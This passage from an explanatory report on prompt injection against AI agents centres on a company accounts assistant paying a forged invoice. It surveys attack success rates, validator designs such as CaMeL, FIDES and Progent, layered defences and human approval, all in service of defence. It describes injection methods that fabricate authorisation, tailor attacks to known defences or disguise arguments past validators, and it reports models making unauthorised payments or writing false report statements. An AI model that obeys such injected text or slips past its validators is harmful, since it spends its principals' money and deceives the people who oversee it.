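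Adapting an attack to a defence once took an expert, but it is becoming easier. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes how coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences and wrote attacks tailored to them. Tailoring the attacks raised their success rates by up to 50–60%.

### Can an attacker always make a forbidden action look legitimate?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that training a model to resist every instruction in an email would not be enough, because an email can mislead the model without giving it an instruction. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should pay if the head did approve it and refuse otherwise.

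Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it may be shared. They apply the same test to actions. An attacker can then lie about one of these elements, for example by inventing an approval that would make a forbidden action appropriate if it were real.

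The argument rests on four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the world, such as whether the head of department approved the refund.
2. An attacker can write the same claims about those facts that an honest sender would write.
3. The agent cannot verify at least some of those claims before it has to decide.
4. An agent with the same information in two cases acts with the same probability in both.

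Let $q$ be the probability that the agent pays when it sees such an email. It wrongly pays with probability $q$ if the approval is false, and wrongly refuses with probability $1-q$ if the approval is real. These error rates add up to 1 whatever the developer does, so one of them must be at least 50%.

The mathematics is sound, but it proves a trade-off, not an impossibility. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian claim in their abstract that an adversary can always construct a context in which a blocked flow appears legitimate. The theorem covers only cases where an honest request and a fraudulent one look identical to the agent, and they say in their appendix that it does not prove that every deployment has such cases. If the assistant can check a claimed approval against a record that the attacker cannot alter, the third premise is false for that claim. They expect unverifiable claims to become more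 common as agents work with less supervision, which is a plausible prediction.

The theorem isn't specific to language models. Code that had only the email to go on would face the same choice between paying fraudsters and refusing honest senders. But a company can use code to set $q$ to exactly 0 for suppliers that are not on the approved list, if it accepts that honest new suppliers will have to wait until someone adds them. Training can bring $q$ close to 0, but it can't guarantee that an attacker won't find an email that raises it again.

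#### How often false claims work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for a task such as a summary, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email. A second model wrote the attacks and revised them after each failure, in three series of up to 15 emails per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, mostly by fabricating evidence that the user had given permission. Unrefined emails that falsely claimed authorisation succeeded 0.67% of the time.

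The test favoured the attacker, though. The attacking model could read the assistant's instructions, which were to send emails without asking whenever it judged that appropriate. A company could have instructed it to send emails only when the user asked. Any email the assistant sent counted as a successful attack, even if it did no harm.

In a separate test, training against injected instructions did not help. When the user had not authorised an email and the incoming email falsely claimed permission, Meta SecAlign sent one in 88% of cases, and the Llama model it was built on did so in 54%. Both models sent emails nearly as often without the false claim, so the main problem was poor judgement about what the user had allowed, which the training did not correct.

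### Replies in defence of low failure rates

#### Attempts cost money

A low failure rate can make an attack unprofitable. If a successful attack is worth £4,200 and 0.1% of attempts succeed, each attempt is worth an average of £4.20 to the attacker. An attacker who has to spend more than that per attempt, perhaps on new email accounts and realistic invoices, will lose money. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, lists raising the cost of attacks as an aim.

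This is a good reason to value learned resistance, but the protection depends on how much the attacker can gain. If the assistant can pay out £500,000, an attempt with the same chance of success is worth £500 on average. An attacker can also send one email to thousands of companies that use the same model, or practise on a private copy of the product and send the real target only a text that worked there. An attacker who wants to do damage may not care about profit.

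#### Defenders can detect and limit attempts

The persistence calculation assumes that nobody stops the attacker. If a company blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt has only a 1% chance overall. David C recommends logging tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and the failed calls may reveal it early. Outside attackers also learn less than those in most tests. A fraudster who emails the accounts assistant can see whether money arrives, but usually not the model's reasoning or how close the attack came to working.

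A model with access to earlier attempts may also become more likely to resist later ones. When Jain and colleagues let the defender keep its memory between rounds, without changing the attacker's instructions, the attack success rate in three scenarios fell from 57.4% to 31.5%.

A model that ignores an injection may produce a normal report and no failed tool call, leaving nothing unusual in the log. Attackers can also change addresses, and any attempts they practise on a private copy never appear in the company's log. When limits on attempts work, it's because code outside the model enforces them. These limits reduce the number of attempts but don't restrict what a successful one can do.

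#### Models keep improving

Failure rates have fallen quickly, as Opus 5's improvement on Opus 4.8 suggests. If this continues, many companies may reasonably accept the remaining risk, at least where a mistake is easy to undo.

The improvement comes from deliberate work on defences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that even highly capable models are vulnerable without such work. Better models also help attackers. OpenAI expects its automated attacker to grow stronger as its underlying models improve. Outsiders lack the company's inside access to its products, but they can also use capable models to write attacks.

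A very low failure rate can also rise when the test changes. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards on. The two tests probably differed, so these results are not evidence that the newer model is worse. But a company would have been wrong to rely on the earlier 0% as a property of Claude in coding tasks.

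### What officials and developers say

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams and social engineering, and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. The post is about a browser agent that can open almost any page and click almost anything, so it is much harder to write rules for than `pay_invoice`. OpenAI advises users to stay logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and give the agent narrow tasks.

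In the same month, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain after every mitigation. He advised them to be wary of any product that claims to stop it, and said that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Both statements are expert judgements about a fast-changing technology, not proofs.

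After Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browsing scenarios, The Decoder suggested in a headline that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Other coverage has been more careful. PYMNTS described an earlier 1% attack success rate against Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. In August 2026, OpenAI published new figures for its GPT-5.6 models, which showed indirect attacks succeeding about 3% to 4% of the time. TechRepublic noted that these figures measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

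David C recommends that designers focus on deterministic safeguards that restrict what the system can do. He cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the accounts assistant would lose access to `pay_invoice` as soon as it read a supplier's email, because suppliers aren't allowed to make payments from the company's account. That would stop attack A, but the assistant could no longer pay an emailed invoice by itself. Attack B could still work if the assistant kept the ability to write its weekly report.

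## How does a validator decide whether a tool call may run?

Taking `pay_invoice` away from the accounts assistant as soon as it reads a supplier's email stops legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones. A validator can be more precise if it checks the payee, the amount, and where those details came from.

### The reference monitor

In computer security, a reference monitor is a program that checks every attempt to use whatever it protects. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and set three requirements:

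- Every action must pass through the monitor.
- The parties it restrains must be unable to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

Developers can easily leave a way around the validator. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator that can run as a separate program between an agent and its tools. There, it can't check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls never reach it. Developers can cover those tools by adding the validator to the agent's own code. Tools that run code leave another gap, because the validator can decide whether the model may run a program but can't control what the program does next. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly therefore recommends isolating such programs and restricting where they can send data.

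The model must have no tool that edits the validator's rules or the records those rules depend on. If the accounts assistant could add suppliers to the approved list, an injection could make it add the attacker's account and then pay it. Aljumaily and colleagues assume in their tests that the attacker can't compromise the monitor, its policy or the tools themselves.

A check against a list of suppliers takes a few lines of code, which an engineer can read and test thoroughly. The larger designs described below need an interpreter, a label tracker or a logic solver, so they are harder to verify, but they are still far easier to verify than a language model.

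The monitor also needs a rule for calls that nobody anticipated. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend refusing such calls by default. They consider this the most critical design pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They suggest using Cedar or Open Policy Agent, two programs that evaluate written access rules, to apply this rule at scale.

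### Why the action must be a typed call

The call `pay_invoice("S-104", 4200)` has a name and two values in known places, so code can compare the supplier with a list and the amount with a limit. Before code could check the sentence "please settle the parts invoice", something would have to work out which supplier and amount it refers to, and O'Reilly argues that only another model can do this for open-ended language. An attacker's email could influence that model too, so the decision would again depend on learned behaviour.

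Shi and colleagues also place their check at the tool call, because an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls.

A model may still have to read an email to find the amount due. O'Reilly's rule is that a value extracted by the model must never count as its own authorisation. If the email gives the amount due as £42,000, the model can propose that amount, but the validator should compare it with the amount owed in the company's own records.

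No schema can capture some decisions, such as whether an email is phishing. For these, the article suggests limiting the consequences by making actions reversible and sending the most serious ones to a person.

### Four checks on one payment

Suppose the company has ordered £4,200 of parts from supplier S-104, and the manager asks the assistant to pay for that order. The week's emails include a forged invoice for £42,000 from an attacker who has taken over the account of S-207, a former supplier still on the approved list. The email gets the model to propose `pay_invoice("S-207", 42000)`, which is attack A.

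Aljumaily and colleagues built four monitors of increasing strength, and the checks below follow their order.

A validator can use a **list of allowed tools** and check only the name of the tool being called. If the assistant doesn't need a deletion tool, the list would leave it out, and the validator would block an injected call to delete files. But the assistant needs `pay_invoice`, so that tool is on the list and the forged payment goes through.

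The validator also checks the values of the call's arguments. Suppose the company's rules require the supplier to be on the approved list and the amount to be no more than £10,000. S-207 is still on the list, but £42,000 is over the limit, so the validator blocks the call. A higher limit might have let the call through. O'Reilly's sample policy for a purchasing agent, for example, has a cap of $50,000 and requires a person to review anything above $10,000. A $42,000 invoice would be under that cap, so only the review could stop it.

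The validator converts every argument value to a standard form before checking it, and rejects any value it can't convert. It then passes the converted values to the tool, which might interpret the originals differently. Without this conversion, if an amount of £42,000 arrives as text, a carelessly written rule that compares only numbers may skip it, while the payment program converts the text to a number and pays. Tests by Aljumaily and colleagues include numbers sent as text, as well as web addresses and file paths that look permitted but lead elsewhere.

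**A capability for the task** The attacker could still ask for £9,000, which is under the limit. To prevent this, trusted code looks up the manager's order in the company's records and issues a capability for one payment of £4,200 to S-104. No payment of any amount to S-207 matches it. The code must take the details from the request and the records, because if it took them from the emailed invoice, the attacker could choose which payment the capability permits.

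| Check | What it examines | £42,000 to S-207 | £42,000 to S-207, sent as text | £9,000 to S-207 | £4,200 to S-104 (the real order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Tool name | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Argument checks | Tool name and values as received | Blocked | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Checks in standard form | Tool name and converted values | Blocked | Blocked | Paid | Paid |
| Capability | Converted values and the manager's task | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Paid |

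In pseudocode, a validator with all four checks looks like this:

```
function handle_payment(call, task):
    if call.tool not in ALLOWED_TOOLS:
        return BLOCKED

    supplier = standard_supplier_id(call.supplier_id)
    amount   = standard_amount(call.amount)
    if either conversion failed:
        return BLOCKED

    if supplier not in APPROVED_SUPPLIERS:
        return BLOCKED
    if amount <= 0 or amount > 10000:
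        return BLOCKED

    permit = task.unused_capability("pay_invoice", supplier, amount)
    if permit does not exist:
        return BLOCKED

    mark permit as used
    return pay_invoice(supplier, amount)
```

If the attacker had taken over S-104's account instead, the capability would have allowed a payment of the £4,200 the company owed, but no more. Capabilities also require a task from which code can work out the permitted action. Here, code can work it out from the order record. If the manager had asked the assistant to deal with whatever the suppliers wanted, the code would have had no trusted information from which to issue a capability.

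### Information-flow rules

A validator can also base its decision on where a call and its arguments came from. To track this, a program labels every piece of data and updates the labels as the agent works. The approach goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work on secure information flow.

#### How labels combine

The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The manager's request and the order records are T, and suppliers' emails are U. When a program combines two values, the result is trusted only if both of them were:

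$$T \sqcup T = T \qquad T \sqcup U = U \qquad U \sqcup U = U$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ is called a join. An untrusted label is a taint, and it spreads to everything that depends on the tainted value.

In ordinary code, it is possible to track exactly which inputs a value depends on. If a program adds two numbers, the sum depends only on those numbers. But any part of a language model's context might have affected its output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the output the join of all the labels in the context. After the accounts assistant has read one supplier's email, every call it writes is labelled untrusted.

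Labels can also protect secrets by listing the people who may read each piece of data. When two pieces are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if the manager and the bookkeeper may read one file, and the manager and the lawyer may read another, only the manager may read a summary of both.

#### Which labels may reach which argument

A policy sets the labels that a tool accepts. As Kolluri and colleagues formulate it, a call may run if:

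$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{ for every argument } i$$

- $\ell$ is the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call, and $\ell_i$ is the label of argument $i$.
- $\pi_f$ and $\pi_i$ are the least trusted labels that the policy accepts for the call and for each argument.
- $\sqsubseteq$ means "at least as trusted as", so T satisfies a rule that accepts U, but U doesn't satisfy a rule that requires T.

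For `pay_invoice`, the company could require T for the decision to call the tool and for every argument. For a tool that sends messages, it could require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text, since a summary of suppliers' emails inevitably depends on what suppliers wrote. To protect secrets, Kolluri and colleagues also use a rule that permits a message only if every recipient may read the data in it.

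If T is required everywhere, the validator blocks attack A because the model wrote the call after reading the emails. It also blocks the legitimate payment of £4,200 if the model read an email before proposing it. To allow legitimate payments, a developer has to keep the emails away from the model that decides what to pay.

### Separating the planner from the emails

Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. One model, the planner, chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns untrusted text, a program stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without seeing the text. If the task requires reading the text, the planner sends the variable to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools.

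An injection can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, but developers can restrict the form of its answers. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a related design, type-directed privilege separation, in which agents without privileges convert untrusted text into values of a few approved types, which exclude free prose. Privileged agents then act on those values. According to Red Hat, this greatly reduces successful injections. It also says that developers have to design the separation for each application, and that agents sometimes fail at tasks because the conversion removes context they need.

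#### CaMeL

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a planner turns the user's request into a small program before any untrusted text arrives. The program fixes which tools run and under what conditions (the control flow), and which results go into which arguments (the data flow). An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks every tool call against the policy before running it.

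For the manager's request, the program would look up the order and pay S-104 the amount in the record. A forged invoice couldn't add a payment to S-207, because the planner had finished the program before anyone opened the email. But if the program took the amount from an email, the quarantined model might return £42,000. The policy for `pay_invoice` would then have to reject any amount that came from an email.

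CaMeL guarantees that injected text can't add steps to the program and that every tool call satisfies the policy. The guarantee assumes that the user's request, the planner and the tools are trustworthy and that the policy is right. It doesn't cover attacks that only change the text of an answer. Aljumaily and colleagues cite CaMeL as solving 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

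The seven-point difference is fairly small, but it affects some kinds of work much more than others. CaMeL can't carry out a request such as "do the tasks listed in this email", because its planner would have to read the email to know which tools to use. Shi and colleagues point out that developers also have to rebuild the internals of an existing agent.

#### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. After each tool call, it compares the result's label with the label of the planner's context. If the result would taint the context, FIDES hides it from the planner in a variable; otherwise the planner sees it. The planner can send a hidden value to a quarantined model, or open it, which makes the context untrusted and rules out some later calls.

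FIDES can also include a value's type in its label. An attacker who influences a yes-or-no answer controls only one bit, but one who influences free text can add new instructions. A company can therefore let the planner act on a yes or no from an email while still refusing free text. In one example, a user wants to book a particular hotel if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews, and the planner sees only its yes-or-no answer on whether the rating is high enough. Fake reviews could produce a wrong "yes", but they couldn't make the planner book a different hotel.

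Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means secret data can't flow directly to a place where an outsider could read it. An outsider may still infer something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Preventing that would mean blocking nearly every call with visible effects once the agent had read anything secret. The protection also assumes that the user and the agent's configuration are trustworthy and that the labels are right.

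The policy matters as much as the tracking. In the tests, the rule for sending money checked only whether the planner had decided on the call in a trusted context, and ignored the labels of the arguments. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay S-104's latest invoice. The planner could decide to call `pay_invoice` without opening the email, and pass in a hidden variable for the amount. If a forged invoice had put £42,000 in that variable, this rule would allow the payment. The accounts assistant needs a rule that also requires a trusted amount, which it could get from the order record.

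After excluding cases that they thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against GPT-4o with no defence. When FIDES hid untrusted text in variables but didn't enforce a policy, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could still open the variables. When FIDES also enforced the policy, none succeeded. The researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks target, so this result shows how well the policy works when the labels are right. A company would have to identify those fields without knowing the attacks.

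The next table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, completed when they were not under attack. The ordinary planner reads every tool result directly.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary planner, no policy | Ordinary planner, policy enforced | FIDES, policy enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel agency | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
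| Bank | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Team chat | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Unweighted average | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than an ordinary planner's under the same policy. However, it was 23 points lower than the rate with no defence. Working with hidden variables accounts for about 6 of those points, since FIDES averaged 78% with the policy switched off. Enforcing the policy accounts for the rest.

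In most of the GPT-4o failures examined, the policy was working as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids for payments. About 44% of the banking tasks depend on untrusted data in this way. An assistant that pays emailed invoices could be unable to complete a similar share of its tasks unless the company can confirm the details from its own records.

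#### Progent

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. It doesn't track labels or hide text. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions on the arguments such as a maximum, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it normally returns an error message so that the agent can try another way to finish the task.

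A rule for the manager's order could allow `pay_invoice` when the supplier is S-104 and the amount is 4,200. Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any untrusted text. The model can propose changes later, as the agent learns more about the task.

An email could influence those later proposals, so Progent checks each one with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that the current policy $P$ allows, and $P'$ the proposed policy. The solver tests whether:

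$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent adopts a new policy automatically if it allows no calls that the old one didn't. If the new policy would allow at least one extra call, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, which means that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval.

Suppose the first policy allows only the £4,200 payment, and the forged invoice leads the model to propose adding a payment to S-207. The solver finds that the change would allow a new call, so it can't take effect automatically. But if the first policy had allowed payments to any supplier, the forged payment would already be permitted, and a proposal to narrow the policy to £42,000 for S-207 would take effect automatically because it only removes permissions. The guarantee therefore depends on how narrowly the model wrote the first policy.

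On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, although the researchers had set it to approve every policy expansion automatically. Only 6% of proposed policy changes were expansions. With no changes, the first policy cut the rate to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed tasks about as well as they did with no defence.

Attacks on a second benchmark, ASB, still succeeded 3.9% of the time, down from 70.3%. Most of the successful attacks used tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, so the model that wrote the policy had allowed them. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero.

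*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that Progent's updates depend on a language model correctly filtering out malicious instructions. The second objection appears to concern a version of Progent without the solver. With the solver, a misled model can't expand the policy by itself, but it still can if a careless approver accepts the change.

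### Planners that know the rules

The planners in CaMeL and FIDES aren't given the policies that the surrounding code enforces. In FIDES, the planner may therefore open a variable unnecessarily and lose access to a tool it needs later. In 2026, Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES to address this. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, gives the planner the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list its planned next calls. A bad plan doesn't weaken security, because the same code still checks every call.

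With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use simulated websites, the user asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent didn't need to read untrusted text to decide what to do. No attacks succeeded against PRUDENTIA, while 15% to 61% succeeded against an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with each of the four models tested.

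Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison overstates how much deterministic defences limit an agent. It compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that can pay, send and delete freely. In practice, many products require an unprotected agent to get a person's approval for such actions. With that requirement, the unprotected agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks unaided, less than half the share that PRUDENTIA completed.

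This comparison is fair for a company that would otherwise have someone approve every payment, but less relevant to one that would let the assistant pay small invoices unsupervised and accept occasional losses. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label rules can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks, because a model can also misunderstand an honest request.

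## What does each layer add when the defences are combined?

A company can protect the accounts assistant with several defences, so an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose the attacker who has taken over S-207's account sends the forged invoice again. A detector may block the email before the model reads it. If it doesn't, a well-trained model will probably ignore the planted instruction. If the model proposes the payment anyway, the validator compares the call with the manager's order and rejects it.

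Some harmful calls will satisfy the validator's rules, so the company can also ask the manager to approve certain calls before they run. To limit the damage from anything that gets past the other layers, it can run the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach.

### Average rate and worst case

Suppose a tester tries $N$ attacks on the assistant. For attack $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that the text gets past any detector and the model proposes the attacker's call. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the validator would let that call run and 0 if it would block it. The average success rate is:

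$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i v_i$$

Better training or a better detector lowers $p_i$, and a stricter validator changes more of the $v_i$ from 1 to 0, so both reduce the average success rate. In the worst case, the model proposes every call the attacker wants, so every $p_i$ is 1. The success rate is then the share of attacks that the validator lets through, and training can't change it.

Suppose there are 20 attacks, the model falls for each one 5% of the time, and the validator would let two of them through. The average success rate is 0.5%, and the worst case, in which the model falls for every attack, is 10%. If further training halves the model's failure rate, the average drops to 0.25% but the worst case is still 10%.

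No real model obeys every injection, so the worst case is an upper bound rather than a prediction. It matters most when a single successful injection would do serious harm, or when an attacker may already have found an injection that works reliably.

### The same tasks with nine defences

Aljumaily and colleagues compared the layers on one set of 13 tasks. Five of the agent's 12 tools read files, emails and other data, which is how the injections arrived. The other seven could change something, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or adjusting industrial equipment. One program, the oracle, judged every run by what the tools had done, independently of the defences.

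The agents ran on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open-weights models. Each combination of model and defence went through 156 attack episodes and 78 episodes without an attack. The next table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's call and how often the attacker achieved their goal.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: goal reached | 7B: proposed | 7B: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
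| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Defensive prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Defensive prompt and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Argument checks in standard form | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Capabilities for the task | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
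| Capabilities, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The validators left the models about as easy to fool as before. With the strongest validator, which combined capabilities with a rule about where confidential data may go, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the validator blocked nearly all of those calls.

The defensive prompt cut the larger model's attack success rate from 86% to 55% but made no significant difference to the smaller model. The detector did much better. With the larger model, spotlighting and a detector stopped every attack, while the strongest validator let 7.7% through. With the smaller model, the same combination of spotlighting and a detector let 10% through. A company that chose the detector based on the larger model's averages would discover this only by testing the combination on the smaller model.

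Two attacks got past the strongest validator with the smaller model, and 12 did with the larger. All 14 came from one task, in which the injection made the agent write a false statement in a report it had permission to write, much like attack B. If the researchers divided the episodes evenly, each task had 12, and the larger model wrote the false statement every time. The strongest validator therefore didn't block this kind of attack with either model, and the attack's success rate depended on how readily the model complied.

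Adding spotlighting and the detector to that validator brought the rate to 0% for both models, so the learned layers helped with the attack that the validator couldn't stop. With 156 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

#### Effects on ordinary work

Even without an attack, the smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40% of ordinary episodes with no defence, and in none with the strongest validator. By blocking these mistakes, the validator raised the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 50% to 71%. With spotlighting and the detector added, that share fell to 44%. The larger model completed at least 95% of ordinary tasks with every defence.

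#### Limits of the test

The attacks were static, and the tests included no frontier model. Aljumaily and colleagues used the measured rates to calculate how often an attacker would succeed by choosing the best kind of attack for each defence and making ten independent attempts. Against the defensive prompt, the attacker would succeed 91% of the time with the smaller model and 85% with the larger. Against spotlighting and the detector, the figures are 38% and 0%.

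Two of the researchers checked the automatic scoring by hand on two samples of 100 episodes, and each agreed with it at least 96% of the time. The scoring counted a false report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed some paraphrased falsehoods, and the true attack success rates may be somewhat higher.

The strongest validator's low rates are also partly due to the test's design, in which the validator's capabilities permit exactly the actions that the oracle counts as authorised. A real company would have to work out the right permissions itself, and would sometimes get them wrong.

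### What the simulations add

The real models always wrote their arguments in an ordinary way, so converting them to a standard form in the validator made no difference. Aljumaily and colleagues also tried 33 variants in which an attacker disguises the arguments, all of which would have worked without a validator. The list of allowed tools admitted 27 of them, simple argument checks admitted 18, checks that used the standard form admitted 6, and capabilities admitted 1. Testing only with ordinary arguments would have missed the difference between the two kinds of argument check.

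The researchers also ran simulations with working code for the tools and validators but a formula in place of the language model. In the table below, a campaign is up to 25 attempts by an attacker who adapts, and a compromised model obeys every injection. Harm is the severity, from 0 to 10, of the worst action carried out, averaged over all episodes with a compromised model.

| Defence (simulated model) | One attempt | Campaign | Compromised model | Harm |
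|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Spotlighting and detector | 7% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of allowed tools | 53% | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Simple argument checks | 15% | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Argument checks in standard form | 15% | 31% | 62% | 2.92 |
| Capabilities for the task | 4% | 8% | 23.1% | 0.69 |
| Capabilities, spotlighting and detector | 0.3% | 8% | 23.1% | 0.69 |

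Adding spotlighting and a detector to the strongest validator cut the success rate of a single attempt from 4% to 0.3%. But it made no difference against a compromised model, which succeeded in 23.1% of episodes (equivalent to three of the 13 tasks) with or without them.

Harm was low in those episodes because the remaining attacks used tools with low severity scores. The scores depend on the tool, not on what the agent does with it, so writing any file scores 3, even if it is a false safety report. If the accounts assistant's false audit sentence led the manager to sign a large contract, a score of 3 would be far too low.

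#### The formula that failed its test

The simulated model's formula resembles the log-odds picture of learned resistance. It starts from a value for the model and the task, adds an amount that grows with the strength of the attack, and subtracts an amount for a defensive prompt or spotlighting. The simulation assumes that, during a campaign, the attack gets stronger with each attempt and the defences inside the prompt weaken. The 100% success rate against spotlighting and the detector depends heavily on this assumption. In a separate, more abstract simulation by the same researchers, persistent attackers beat spotlighting only about 22% to 45% of the time.

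Aljumaily and colleagues then tested the formula on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with six levels of attack strength and 24 samples at each level. According to the formula, the model should have followed the injected instructions more often at each higher level. Instead the rates were 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4%, a pattern extremely unlikely under the formula. The levels turned out to be different kinds of attack rather than points on one scale. Attacks claiming that the document's owner required the action worked half the time, while those presented as urgent system notices hardly ever worked.

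The defensive prompt had no detectable effect in this test either. The model obeyed 20 of 144 injections without it and 18 of 144 with it. At the two highest levels, 42% and 50% of the outputs weren't readable as tool calls, so the low rates there may not reflect resistance.

When the researchers put the measured rates into the simulation, ten attempts with the most effective kind of attack still got past the defensive prompt 99.5% of the time. Spotlighting with a detector failed 86.5% of the time, assuming a detection rate of 60%. The rate for a compromised model stayed at 23.1% behind the strongest validator, because such a model follows every injection regardless of what the formula predicts.

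### Human approval

Human approval is most useful for calls that a validator can't check. In the simulations, asking a person to approve only the most severe actions added no protection beyond the strongest validator, because the validator had already blocked every such unauthorised action. The remaining attacks used milder actions, which nobody reviewed.

Taint is a better trigger for human review. Once untrusted content has tainted the session, a person reviews even minor actions such as writing a report. In the simulation, this review cut a compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and the harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but it also produced 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. The accounts assistant reads suppliers' emails every week, so the manager would have to review every weekly report. The manager would catch a false audit claim only by knowing or checking whether the audit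 took place.

#### Reviewers get tired

The simulated reviewer catches a harmful request with probability:

$$h = 0.9 \times \max(0.3,\ 1-0.3L) \times 0.93^{k}$$

- $L$ is the average number of approval requests per ordinary task, which stands for the reviewer's workload.
- $k$ counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier approval requests in the same episode.

At 0.57 requests per task, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful requests at first, but only about 36% once $k$ reaches ten. Asking about fewer actions can therefore make the review more effective. When the simulated reviewer saw every action of severity 3 or more, it received 0.93 requests per ordinary task and the harm was 0.26. When it saw the most severe actions in every session but the rest only in tainted sessions, it received 0.38 requests and the harm was 0.19.

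These numbers come from assumptions about the reviewer, and real people may do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the command in an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

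The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also using the experiment to justify replacing human approval with a classifier. But Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people approve requests out of habit. Users accept 97% of requests to run a command, yet they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A manager who approves a few payments a week, each with a clear amount and payee, may be more careful than a developer who sees dozens of commands a day.

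#### Approval budgets

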